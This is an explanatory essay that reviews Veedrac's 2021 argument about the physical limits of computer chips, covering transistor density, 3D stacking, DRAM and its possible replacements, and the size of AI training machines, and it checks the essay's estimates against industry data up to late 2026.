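# Veedrac on the physical limits of computing hardware and the room left for improvement

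## What Veedrac set out to estimate in 2021

In December 2021, Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on computer hardware, posted a long essay titled *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* on LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors engineers can fit on a given area of computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Transistors are the tiny switches that make up processors and much of their memory, so for half a century the law has served as a rough guide to how fast computers improve. Veedrac disagreed with the many people in and around the chip industry who thought the law was over or nearly over. In the essay, Veedrac estimates how much room physics leaves for better computers and considers whether AI developers are likely to run out of it.

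Veedrac was arguing against the view that AI, which had recently advanced by using more computing power, could not advance much further that way. On this view, transistors had stopped shrinking or soon would, and building ever larger machines from parts that no longer improved would cost too much. The costs already looked daunting. A new chip factory could cost $20 billion, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, expected to spend $100 billion on new capacity over three years. Only a few companies could afford models the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and they had already taken the easy step from a few machines to a whole data centre.

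### What is on a chip

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. In the standard type, as the physicist Richard Jones describes it in *Moore's Law, past and future*, current runs along a silicon channel between two contacts. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from a metal electrode called the gate, whose voltage controls the current. A handful of transistors wired together can check whether two inputs are both on, but useful arithmetic takes far more. Veedrac estimates that a graphics processor (GPU) needs one or two million transistors for every 32-bit calculation it completes per clock tick.

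Manufacturers build chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which they then cut up. The transistors lie in a single sheet at the silicon's surface, under many levels of wiring. "Layer" here means one such sheet together with its wiring. An ordinary processor has one layer, and 3D stacking adds more on top. The finest wiring consists of parallel lines, and half the distance from one line to the next is the half-pitch, the usual measure of how fine a pattern a factory can make. At a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), lines about 8 nanometres wide alternate with gaps of the same width. That width is about 16 repeats of silicon's crystal lattice.

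Two kinds of memory matter to the argument. SRAM stores a bit in a small circuit, usually of six transistors, that uses feedback to hold its state. It is fast and sits on the processor chip, but it takes up a lot of room. DRAM stores a bit as charge in a capacitor accessed through a single transistor, which makes it denser and slower than SRAM. Factories generally make it on separate chips.

Transistor density matters for AI because a neural network mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and many of those operations can run at once. A designer can therefore use extra transistors to add arithmetic units that work in parallel. This is much harder in a general-purpose processor, which runs instructions one after another. Veedrac's evidence came from video games. Nvidia's RTX 3090 had about 9.4 times the transistors of the 2011 GTX 590 and ran games about 5.4 times as fast. AI calculations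 are more regular than games, so Veedrac expected them to benefit at least as reliably. That seems a reasonable guess, but one pair of graphics cards is weak evidence, and Veedrac warned against relying on the exact ratio.

### Who said there was a wall

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said bluntly in 2019 that "Moore's law has finished." The transcript in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unplugged* shows that he was explaining why chips had to specialise, and meant that customers could no longer get more performance without spending more money or using more power. He said performance used to grow tenfold every five years but now grew a few percent a year, perhaps two- to fourfold in a decade. Tenfold in five years is a doubling every eighteen months, much faster than transistor density has grown over the long run. Huang was talking about performance at a fixed cost and Veedrac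 about transistors per square millimetre, so both could be right. Club386's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told me how AI will dominate PC gaming* reports that Huang said again at a trade show in 2026 that the law had ended.

The more serious authority was the semiconductor industry's shared technical forecast, the IRDS. In the lithography chapter of IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), a committee of engineers set out the dimensions they expected logic chips to need:

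| Year of production | Industry's name for the generation | Metal half-pitch | Gate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5 nm" | 15 nm | 18 nm |
| 2022 | "3 nm" | 12 nm | 16 nm |
| 2025 | "2.1 nm" | 10 nm | 14 nm |
| 2028 | "1.5 nm" | 8 nm | 12 nm |
| 2031 | "1.0 nm equivalent" | 8 nm | 12 nm |
| 2034 | "0.7 nm equivalent" | 8 nm | 12 nm |

The generation names do not match physical sizes. Nothing in the wiring of the "1.5 nm" generation measures 1.5 nanometres, and Jones calls the number a marketing device. Veedrac was objecting to the last three rows, which show that dimensions stop shrinking after 2028. The committee still expected chips to become denser after that by stacking devices on top of one another, which would make cost and manufacturing defects the main worries.

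In the passages Veedrac quoted, the roadmap's engineers attributed the stop to what transistors would need, and explicitly not to the tools that print the patterns. An earlier white paper from the same roadmap effort, reported in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, explains why. As gates get closer together, they leave no room for the contacts that carry current in and out of each transistor. The channel also can't usefully get much shorter than about 12 nanometres, because the gate loses control of the current. The 2020 table stops at that same length. The committee also left 8-nanometre lines off its list of patterns with known manufacturing solutions, but better printing alone would not have moved the stopping point.

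The projected end of shrinking moved from about 2024 in the white paper to 2028 in the 2020 edition. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac's own review of the essay, reports that the 8-nanometre half-pitch has since slipped to 2033. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) still projects a switch from shrinking to stacking.

### Fifty years of doublings

Gordon Moore proposed his law in 1965, based on four data points. It originally concerned the cost of each component on a chip. Adding components lowered that cost until defects ruined too many chips. The number of components that minimized the cost per component was about 50 at the time and was doubling every year. People now use the name for several things. The LessWrong post *Has Moore's Law actually slowed down?* defines it as the transistor count of processor chips doubling about every two years, while Jones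 notes that others use it for computing power in general, or even for the idea that all technology accelerates.

Veedrac used transistor density on the most advanced chips as the measure, because chip area is a commercial choice. A phone processor of the time covered 88 square millimetres, Nvidia's A100 covered 826, and Cerebras sold a single device of 46,225 that took up a whole wafer. Veedrac found that density had doubled every 2.5 years for 50 years, with very little deviation from that trend.

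The essay also puts the total improvement over those 50 years at more than 30 million times, which is inconsistent with a doubling every 2.5 years. That rate gives twenty doublings in 50 years, or an improvement of about 1.05 million times. Reaching 30 million takes nearly 25 doublings, or one every two years.

Transistor counts support the smaller total. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors on about 12 square millimetres, or roughly 190 per square millimetre. Apple's M1 of 2020, the densest chip on Veedrac's plot, has 16 billion on about 120 square millimetres, or roughly 130 million per square millimetre. Density therefore rose about 700,000-fold in 49 years, doubling every 2.5 years. The smaller total also fits the essay's figure of a roughly 300-fold rise in density between 2000 and 2021, since doubling every two years would have produced a rise of well over a thousandfold.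 The 30 million looks more like growth in transistors per chip, which also includes the effect of chips getting larger. Apple's M1 Max of 2021, with 57 billion transistors, has about 25 million times as many as the 4004. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which starts from present densities.

It is harder to tell how well the trend was holding up in 2021, because a straight line through fifty years of data can hide a slowdown in the last few. Veedrac's line ends on the M1, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later* acknowledges that this chip sat above the trend. Jones uses the dimensions of each chip generation since 1994 and finds a doubling every 2.2 years up to 2002, then slightly slower growth until 2009. A redesigned transistor kept the trend going for roughly another decade, after which Jones finds a marked levelling off.

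Veedrac replied that people had raised such worries before. In May 2000, an *MIT Technology Review* article already called predictions of the end of Moore's law an industry joke, then explained that this time might be different because the industry's own roadmap listed problems with "no known solutions". The industry solved them. Veedrac concluded that another alarm deserves caution unless it comes with "qualitatively better justification". The 2020 roadmap arguably had such a justification. The earlier roadmap listed problems that might still be solved, whereas the 2020 committee described a transistor that would stop working well if anyone made it smaller.

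### The trend that did stop

Veedrac also offered a counterexample involving Dennard scaling, the rule that transistors get faster and use less power as they shrink. If every dimension and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. The energy of each switching event depends on capacitance times voltage squared, so it drops to 0.7³, or about a third. Each transistor can also switch about 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half the power it did before. The chip, with twice as many transistors, therefore runs 1.4 times as fast and gives off the same heat.

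Dennard scaling held through the 1980s and 1990s and broke down in the mid-2000s. Designers could not keep lowering the voltage, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. Once voltage stopped falling with size, heat became the constraint. Jones credits the combination of Moore's law and Dennard scaling with a more than thousandfold rise in computing power over about two decades, and says the slowdown in raw computing power began when Dennard scaling ended.

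Density kept rising afterwards, so Veedrac could treat the two trends separately. Veedrac concludes that an exponential trend that depends on physical scaling can end abruptly, which applies to density too.

### What Veedrac claimed, and how firmly

Looking back four years later, Veedrac restated the argument as four points:

1. Current data showed stronger trends in device scaling than Veedrac had expected before looking.
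2. Claimed physical limits often greatly understate how much scaling is possible in theory, both in how small devices can get and in how closely they can pack.
3. If shrinking does run out, there are plausible ways to make chips much cheaper, and failing that, people with the money and the motive to build bigger anyway.
4. Physical limits place effectively no bound on the size of AI systems.

The essay's claims are loose enough that one commenter, jacob_cannell, wanted to bet against Veedrac but couldn't work out what the bet would be. The essay says that Moore's law will end, and that it might well end soon or suddenly. Veedrac called this legitimate uncertainty and replied with a list of more definite stances. Veedrac thought claims that the law was already dead were exaggerated, judging by past and current trends. Progress would continue as usual until about 2028, when stacking was due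 to take over according to the roadmap. Barring major changes in chip design, AI performance would grow roughly with transistor density multiplied by clock frequency. Some new memory technology would replace DRAM, probably within the decade. Stacking and similar methods would keep progressing, at a rate Veedrac declined to name. The size of AI systems would grow with the money spent on them, and budgets would limit that growth before physics did.

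Cannell answered the last of these by saying that anyone can always spend more, and that this has nothing to do with Moore's law. That seems right, and it applies to much of the third and fourth points above, which could hold even if transistors never improved again.

A different problem with the stance on 2028 is that the roadmap's own dimensions don't look much like business as usual. Jones estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the spacing of the metal lines by the spacing of the gates. The 2020 roadmap's figures give 1,440 square nanometres (30 × 48) in 2020 and 640 (16 × 40) in 2028. That is a 2.25-fold improvement in eight years, while doubling every 2.5 years would give about a ninefold one. Designers have other ways to pack circuits more tightly, so real chips could improve by more than 2.25 times, but they would have to improve by much more to match that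 doubling rate.

### Three things a "limit" can be

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "limit", which people in this debate use for at least three different things.

The 8-nanometre half-pitch is a planning limit based on what a committee expects the industry to need and be able to make at a tolerable cost, and the next committee can revise it.

A technology limit is the most that a known kind of device could achieve if fully developed, and it applies only to that kind of device. The flat transistor reached its limit around 2012, when engineers could shrink it no further. They then turned the channel on its side so that it stood up from the silicon like a fin, and density kept rising.

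A physical limit is a bound that the laws of nature prevent any design from passing. Current computing hardware is very far from the known limits. Jones points out that present-day logic uses several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

Headroom, the factor by which hardware could still improve before reaching a stated limit, depends on which of these limits someone has in mind. The roadmap's engineers could be right that features stop shrinking at 8 nanometres, and Veedrac could also be right that physics would allow something far denser. Most of Veedrac's case consists of showing that the planning limit falls far short of the other two. That is a good answer to anyone who says physics is about to stop computers from improving, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the next step will be too difficult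 or too expensive. Veedrac conceded this, writing that what remains are "limits of practice and limits of insight".

The essay measures the remaining room for improvement mainly in atoms and distances: how many atoms a transistor takes up, how many layers fit in a given thickness, and how far apart two parts of a machine can be before signals between them arrive too late. Veedrac describes many of the numbers as Fermi estimates, rough calculations from round figures, and asks readers not to treat them as precise even where they look precise. The essay says little about energy apart from a short argument that cooling is manageable, and it sets no bound on how much computing can be done per joule.

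## How small transistors could get and how many could be stacked

Veedrac started from Nvidia's Ampere graphics processors, which AI developers were using in 2021 and which had about 50 million transistors per square millimetre. If transistors kept shrinking until 2028, as the industry's roadmap then projected, Veedrac expected about a billion per square millimetre in a single layer, or 20 times as many. Veedrac also considered two larger gains, from stacking layers and from making each layer thinner, but had less evidence for them.

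### From 50 million to a billion

Existing technology could supply part of the factor of 20. Nvidia made its Ampere chips on older processes than the one used for Apple's M1, which had 2²⁷, or about 134 million, transistors per square millimetre. GPUs could therefore become 2.7 times as dense by catching up with the M1. The remaining factor of about 7.5 had to come from new technology.

Veedrac doesn't show how the roadmap leads to a billion transistors per square millimetre. The figure fits Moore's law, since doubling the M1's density every 2.5 years gives about 1.2 billion by 2028. But the roadmap's dimensions allow only a 2.25-fold increase in density between 2020 and 2028, which would take the M1's density to about 300 million. Cleverer circuit layouts would have had to supply another factor of three.

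### A hundred layers

Veedrac next imagined a block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres tall, with 100 layers of logic, each 40 micrometres thick. At a billion transistors per square millimetre in each layer, the block would hold 90 trillion, which Veedrac rounds to 100 trillion. Veedrac says this is about 50 times as many as in the CS-2, the wafer-scale processor Cerebras was selling. The CS-2 has 2.6 trillion transistors, according to the slides for Imperial College London's *Advanced Computer Architecture*, so the ratio is closer to 40, a small error for such a rough estimate.

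Veedrac thought 100 layers possible because Intel was already selling 144-layer flash memory, the kind used in phones and solid-state drives. Veedrac concluded only that logic stacked very high was "far from provably intractable", and added that AI chips might suit such stacking because their work is regular and much of their area is memory.

Flash memory is a weaker precedent for stacking than it looks, because of how factories make it. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) explain in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that machines lay down alternating films of conductor and insulator, then etch deep holes through the pile and fill them. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting film, so one round of etching makes about a hundred layers of cells. SK Hynix, a large memory maker, seems to reach its limit at about 120 layers per pile, because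 a hole a hundred times as deep as it is wide is hard to keep straight. Its 321-layer flash is therefore three piles built one on top of another. Going from 238 layers to 321 took about 30% more process steps for 35% more layers, so most of the steps saved by etching many layers together are lost once the factory has to start a new pile.

Logic has no equivalent of the shared hole, because each layer has its own intricate pattern of transistors and wires that a factory has to print separately. Each layer Veedrac had in mind is also 40 micrometres thick, which is thicker than all 144 layers of a flash chip together, and is more like a finished chip that has been ground thin. Manufacturers do stack finished chips, but not 100 high. The memory on Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU comes in stacks of 12. Logic also switches constantly and gives off heat throughout the stack, while most of a flash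 chip is idle at any moment.

Stacking finished layers also reduces a chip's area but not the amount of silicon it needs. The hundredth layer takes about as much work to make as the first, whereas shrinking made each transistor cheaper. A stack of 100 layers could be worth building for its short connections, but it would not by itself continue the fall in cost that Moore's law originally described.

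### Counting atoms

Veedrac estimated how far even this imagined block is from what physics allows by comparing its use of atoms with DNA's. The block contains about 2×10²³ silicon atoms, or 2×10⁹ per transistor. Veedrac allows about five times as many for a bit of SRAM, or 10¹⁰. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in a 1959 lecture, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, that DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. The block is therefore about 10⁸ times less efficient with atoms than DNA is.

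DNA proves that matter can hold information that densely, but DNA is not a switch, and the count of 50 atoms leaves out the machinery that reads it. Veedrac acknowledged that AI needs memory it can read and rewrite quickly, and didn't assume that computers would get anywhere near 50 atoms.

The more modest proposal was a transistor as short as it is wide. At a billion per square millimetre, each transistor occupies a square about 32 nanometres, or 120 atoms, on a side. A cube of that width contains 1.7 million atoms. Allowing ten times as much for wiring and power gives about 2×10⁷ atoms per transistor, 100 times fewer than in the original block.

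That factor of 100 comes entirely from thinner layers, since the transistor's footprint stays the same. Each layer, including the tenfold allowance, goes from 40 micrometres thick to about 0.3, so a block 4 millimetres tall would have about 12,500 layers. Veedrac named no technology that could achieve this and wrote that it was unclear what could.

Veedrac didn't multiply the gains together. Doing so with the essay's figures gives these totals, which are arithmetic on Veedrac's numbers and not claims Veedrac made:

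| Design | Transistors per mm² of chip area | Gain over 2021 GPUs | Atoms per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 GPU, one layer | 5×10⁷ | 1 | 4×10¹⁰ |
| Projected 2028 density, one layer | 10⁹ | 20 | 2×10⁹ |
| 100 layers, each 40 micrometres thick | 10¹¹ | 2,000 | 2×10⁹ |
| Same height, layers 0.3 micrometres thick | about 10¹³ | about 200,000 | 2×10⁷ |

The atom counts for single layers assume the same 40-micrometre thickness. Only the factor of 20 was supported by an industry plan and a long trend. Veedrac supported the 100 layers with an analogy, and the thinner layers with little more than the observation that biology makes small switches.

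### Density since 2021

In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac found that the densest chips on sale in 2025 had about 180 million transistors per square millimetre, only about 35% more than the M1. Five years of doublings at the old rate would have given 540 million. Veedrac called the shortfall "a stark lack of progress", but noted that the M1 had been above the trend and that density had often fallen about this far behind just before a major new process.

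If density had returned to doubling every 2.5 years from that point, it would reach a billion in 2031, three years late. At the pace of 2020 to 2025, it would take until the 2050s.

Much of the shortfall came from SRAM. The N3E version of TSMC's "3 nm" generation has an SRAM cell identical to that of N5, the "5 nm" process Apple used for the M1. Logic did get denser. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) lists TSMC's densest logic at 138 million transistors per square millimetre for N5 and 224 million for N3P, a later "3 nm" version. But if SRAM covers a third of a chip and stays the same size while the logic becomes 1.6 times as dense, the whole chip becomes only about a third denser, which is roughly the gain Veedrac found. Veedrac admitted to missing how critical SRAM's failure to shrink would be.

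The next generation of processes is expected to improve SRAM density only a little. TSMC and Intel both promised about 38 million bits per square millimetre for their "2 nm" class processes, which Veedrac puts at just under a 20% improvement. Even that gain may come more from the circuits around the cells than from the cells themselves, because More Than Moore lists a Synopsys design that reaches the same density on TSMC's older "3 nm" process.

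Sources disagree about the size of TSMC's newest SRAM cell. More Than Moore gives 0.0175 square micrometres, about 18% less than in the Synopsys design, while Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) reports that TSMC's cells have barely changed since 2020. The second account seems more likely, since Intel gets the same memory density from a cell of 0.021 square micrometres. Le Comptoir du Hardware expects A14 to shrink the cell by nearly 20%, and TSMC plans to produce A14 in 2028 (Design & Reuse, *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028*). If so, the cell will have lost about a fifth of its area in eight years, whereas under Moore's law it would have lost almost nine-tenths.

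### Two readings of the delay

The roadmap now projects a 7-nanometre half-pitch in 2034, a year after the delayed 8-nanometre one. Veedrac suggests that shrinking may have reached a plateau, or that engineers may have kept finding easier improvements and put off the hard one. Chipmakers put off extreme ultraviolet (EUV) printing in this way for years, using repeated exposures on older machines instead.

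The roadmap's engineers lean towards the second explanation. They point out that moving the power wiring to the back of a chip makes circuits smaller without finer lines, and that packing several chips closely together reduces the need to shrink anything. Veedrac thought the evidence fit both explanations but "certainly favours Moore hitting issues".

That judgment seems right, at least for density. Power wiring on the back of the chip raises density just as finer lines do. If such techniques had made up for the shrinkage that didn't happen, transistors per square millimetre would have kept rising at the old rate. Better packaging can make a computer faster without changing that number, so it may explain why the industry felt less urgency, but it doesn't make the forecast correct. The 2033 date could easily move again, since IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists a new edition or update for every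 year since 2020, most recently 2025.

### Where density stands in late 2026

"2 nm" chips are now on sale. More Than Moore gives their densest logic as 184 million transistors per square millimetre for Intel, 206 million for Samsung and 236 million for TSMC. Whole chips are often less dense than such figures. Apple's A14 phone processor of 2020 reached 134 million, only 78% of the theoretical density of its process, TSMC's N5, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. The theoretical figures also depend on the formula used. SemiAnalysis' percentage implies about 172 million for N5, while More Than Moore gives 138 million.

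Koch and Patel (2025) report in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* that TSMC claimed a density gain of just over 15% for its "2 nm" process. That would raise the 2025 whole-chip density from 180 million to about 210 million. Apple announced its first "2 nm" processor, the A20 Pro, in September 2026. Schilling (2026) reports in *Apple A20 Pro* that it is the same size as the A19 Pro but has more hardware, which is consistent with a density gain but doesn't show how large it is.

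GPUs have done better. Nvidia's Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres. That is about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, 4.2 times Veedrac's figure for 2021 and slightly ahead of a doubling every 2.5 years. But the M1 was already 2.7 times as dense as Nvidia's chips, so density at the leading edge has risen by a factor of only about 1.6. Reaching a billion per square millimetre would still take nearly five times Rubin's density.

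Current plans don't close that gap soon. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* sets out the dimensions projected by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chipmakers. Multiplying the spacing of the gates by the height of a row of logic gives a rough measure of how much area circuits need. The last column below uses that measure to scale up TSMC's 236 million:

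| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing | Row height | Implied logic density per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 236 million |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 290 million |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 360 million |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 450 million |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 560 million |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 770 million |

On these figures, density doubles about every seven years and is still below a billion in 2038, even though the later rows assume stacked transistors. The 290 million for 2028 is close to the 300 million implied by the 2020 roadmap's dimensions. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* gives a wire pitch of 22 nanometres for the N2 generation. That is a half-pitch of 11 nanometres, compared with the 10 that the 2020 roadmap had for 2025, so engineers have so far kept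 fairly close to their plan for the wires. Veedrac's figure of a billion was too high largely because the roadmap never implied a density that high.

Transistors may not have reached their physical minimum size. The 2020 roadmap stopped at a gate length of 12 nanometres, and many engineers thought silicon would fail below about 10, because electrons would tunnel through the barrier meant to block them when the transistor is off. Koch and Patel report that Intel has since made a silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate that switches off nearly as sharply as theory allows, though its control over leakage still needs work. The result supports Veedrac's view that people underestimate how far devices can shrink, but a shorter gate doesn't necessarily bring transistors closer together, since each still needs contacts on both sides. Imec's engineers expect gate spacing to stay at 42 nanometres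 for about five years from 2030.

### Two tiers of transistors

Engineers now expect most further gains in density to come from stacking at a much smaller scale than Veedrac's 40-micrometre layers. Modern logic pairs two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts one on top of the other. Koch and Patel estimate that this increases density about 1.5-fold. Density doesn't double, partly because wires have to get past one transistor to reach the other.

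The main difficulty is building the upper transistor without ruining the lower one, because some manufacturing steps require high temperatures. In tests that More Than Moore describes, conventional methods raised the voltage needed to switch a transistor on from 0.35 to 0.55 volts and increased leakage through its gate about a hundredfold. IBM found a sequence of steps that avoids most of this damage.

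TSMC showed a working CFET inverter, the simplest logic gate, at the end of 2024. A year later it presented SRAM and a ring oscillator, which is a loop of inverters, and Wong and colleagues thought TSMC had gone much further than anyone expected. The following June, IBM (2026) announced a stacked design called the nanostack, with nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail. More Than Moore calculates that this is 667 million per square millimetre, but gets only 380 to 550 million from the dimensions of the circuits. Some caution is reasonable because IBM advertised 333 million per square millimetre for its own "2 nm" technology in 2021, and no "2 nm" process on More Than Moore's list has reached that yet.

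There is also some dispute about what counts as density once chips have more than one level. Huawei has begun quoting figures that add up the transistors in separate layers of logic bonded together. More Than Moore objects that anyone could then multiply a chip's density by five just by bonding five chips. Veedrac's 2,000-fold total also adds up layers, which contribute a factor of 100. A CFET is closer to ordinary shrinking, since both its transistors belong to the same small circuit.

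The nanostack offers a known way to begin stacking, which Veedrac's thinnest layers lacked. IBM joins its two tiers with a film less than 30 nanometres thick, less than a tenth of the 0.3 micrometres that Veedrac's estimate allows for a whole layer. IBM's engineers told More Than Moore that they could add more tiers because each has its own power and signal wiring.

So far engineers have stacked two layers of transistors. The engineers behind the 2020 roadmap expected stacking to take over after 2028, but imec's engineers now expect CFETs in about 2033, and IBM expects its version to take five years or more to reach the market. IBM's *What is a nanostack?* explains that the company's engineers must first improve how heat escapes from the stack, find ways to inspect buried transistors and get design software that works in three dimensions. Veedrac's review called the larger gains from 3D stacking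 "too speculative to judge", and that is still true of 100 layers of logic.

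## Memory and the size of the whole computer

Denser logic helps AI developers only if memory keeps up, and Veedrac expected memory to limit computers before transistor density did. DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, improved exponentially until about 2010, when its prices and capacities stagnated. It had become a large part of a machine's cost. One graphics card of 2020 carried about $210 worth of DRAM at retail prices and sold for $649. A commenter on the essay estimated that a core of one Amazon server processor cost about $5 and its accompanying DRAM about $12.

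### Why DRAM stalled

The capacitor in a DRAM cell has two conducting surfaces separated by a thin insulator. The charge it can hold at a given voltage is proportional to the area of those surfaces. To read the cell, the chip releases this charge onto a long wire, and the charge has to change the wire's voltage enough for a circuit at the far end to detect. Finer wires don't make that easier, so each capacitor needs about the same surface area however small the cell becomes.

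Manufacturers kept the area up by making capacitors tall and narrow. The area of a cylinder's side is proportional to its width times its height. Fitting twice as many cylinders on a chip while keeping each one's side area the same means making them 1.4 times narrower and 1.4 times taller, so every doubling of density doubles the ratio of height to width. Veedrac cited projections that this ratio would reach about 100:1 fairly soon, which is roughly where makers of flash memory have trouble etching straight holes. Veedrac added that a capacitor has a minimum width, which depends on its insulator and the voltage the insulator can withstand.

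### Veedrac's case for a replacement

All of these problems come from storing bits in capacitors, and Veedrac argued that memory doesn't need capacitors. SRAM doesn't use them, but it is bulky because an ordinary transistor loses its state when its input disappears. Other kinds of switch keep their state without one. Any device with two states that a circuit can read and change could in principle serve as memory. Memory cells can also be slower than logic and use more energy per switch, because a computer accesses only a few of them at a time.

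Veedrac's example was NRAM, a memory made of carbon nanotubes. Each cell is a switch containing a jumble of nanotubes, which a voltage can push together to close the switch or apart to open it. Nantero, the company developing it, expected to fit 640 megabits per square millimetre in one layer, compared with 315 for Micron's forthcoming DRAM. Nantero also described chips with 8 layers of cells, stacked 16 high. Those 128 layers would hold about 10 gigabytes per square millimetre, or 260 times as much as Micron's single layer. Only a factor of two comes from the nanotubes, and the rest comes from stacking.

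Veedrac wrote that one 8-layer NRAM chip covering a Cerebras CS-2, the wafer-scale processor, would hold 240 terabytes. This is a mistake, because eight layers over 46,225 square millimetres hold about 237 tera*bits*, or 30 terabytes. That is still more than 700 times the CS-2's 40 gigabytes of SRAM, so the error doesn't affect the essay's conclusion that memory has a lot of headroom.

Veedrac claimed that there were so many candidate technologies, and so much demand, that it was "all but inevitable" that one would replace DRAM, but did not predict that it would be NRAM. Ten technologies with a 10% chance each would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success if their chances were independent, but they aren't. Each has to compete on cost with a product that factories have been refining for decades, and whatever makes that hard for one probably makes it hard for the rest.

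### The boring solution

Four years later, Veedrac reported that the new memory technologies had "all gone quiet", particularly after the end of 3D XPoint, which Intel and Micron had developed together. DRAM had meanwhile kept improving at about a factor of two per decade, which is slow but faster than Veedrac had expected.

The more likely successor is now 3D DRAM, in which manufacturers would build many layers of cells within one chip. Designs typically lay the capacitors on their sides, so lengthening them does not require deeper holes. Veedrac still thought memory could improve greatly in principle, but admitted overestimating how much it helps to have ten possible solutions and underweighting "the most boringly normal possible solution". The essay had mentioned stacked DRAM in a sentence after the more exotic options.

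At the time of Veedrac's review, 3D DRAM was planned but not yet a product. AI developers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which manufacturers stack finished DRAM chips and place the stack beside the processor. An HBM stack has 12 chips, already close to the 16 that Nantero described, but each chip lacks the several layers of cells that 3D DRAM would add.

AI companies want far more of this memory than the industry can make. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, traces shortages across many industries to AI's demand for HBM. Worldwide DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Shipments had grown only about 4%, so buyers were paying about 4.5 times as much per unit. An ordinary laptop memory chip cost $27.50 in October, the nineteenth month in a row of record prices, as Rojas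 (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*.

Price rises slowed in the fourth quarter, but relief doesn't look close. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Howell also sees a risk that manufacturers will eventually build too much capacity.

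Veedrac was therefore right that memory would be a problem sooner than logic. The immediate cause is a lack of factory capacity, but slow progress in density makes the problem worse. DRAM density grows by only about 7% a year, doubling each decade, so manufacturers can meet a sudden rise in demand only by processing more wafers.

### A grid of neighbours

Veedrac then considered how large a single computer could grow, using the example of Dojo, a supercomputer Tesla had announced for training AI. Tesla placed 25 of its D1 chips in a five-by-five grid to form a tile, and joined 120 tiles together. Each tile could exchange 9 terabytes per second with the neighbour on each side, while Nvidia's A100 could exchange 0.6 terabytes per second with other GPUs.

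Tesla had not made the arrangement of the tiles clear, so Veedrac assumed a grid of 12 by 10. A cut through the middle would cross ten links, which together carry 90 terabytes per second. A grid like this is easy to extend, since a new tile connects only to its neighbors, but the capacity across the middle grows more slowly than the number of tiles. Four times as many tiles have only twice as many links across the middle, so a large grid works well only if most data travel a short distance.

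Neural networks can meet that condition. They consist of layers, each using the results of the one before. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a machine like Dojo could give each layer roughly one tile and pass the results from neighbour to neighbour. This is called pipeline parallelism. To avoid leaving most tiles idle, engineers split the data into small portions and send them through one after another, as on an assembly line.

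Veedrac also imagined a model 1,000 times as large as GPT-3 on a machine with 100 times as many tiles. The model might have only ten times as many layers, which leaves about ten tiles per layer. Those tiles would have to combine their partial results after each matrix multiplication, but they could sit together in a small block. For longer distances, the start-up Ayar Labs offered optical links of up to 2 kilometres with a delay of about 10 microseconds, most of it the time light takes to cross the fibre. If each of 1,000 layers added one such delay, the total would be 10 milliseconds. Veedrac concluded that physics didn't seem to be the limiting factor.

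Dojo failed, and in the later review Veedrac called its D1 a "failed custom chip" and regretted emphasizing it so much, but thought the rest of the argument had held up. Veedrac had also heard that the reasons for the failure were not the ones people would guess, but declined to repeat them. The failure of one company's chip is weak evidence about grids in general, and companies have since built much larger machines, mostly by gradually extending existing designs.

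### What $10 billion would buy

Veedrac imagined spending $10 billion to show that money could buy a machine on this scale. A wafer from a leading factory cost about $20,000, so $2 billion would buy 100,000 wafers, or half a month's output from one large factory. The other $8 billion would turn each wafer into a working computer like the CS-2. Cerebras had discussed using 1,000 such machines to train a model with 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in a year.

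In reply to a comment, Veedrac wrote that the whole machine would need about as much power as the largest solar parks at the time. That seems right, since Cerebras rated the CS-2 at up to 23 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 2.3 gigawatts before cooling. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in late 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, gives 350 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis and 240 megawatts for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Their owners planned to expand them to 1.5 and 1.2 gigawatts respectively. The developer Crusoe was building a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming, designed to allow expansion to 10 gigawatts.

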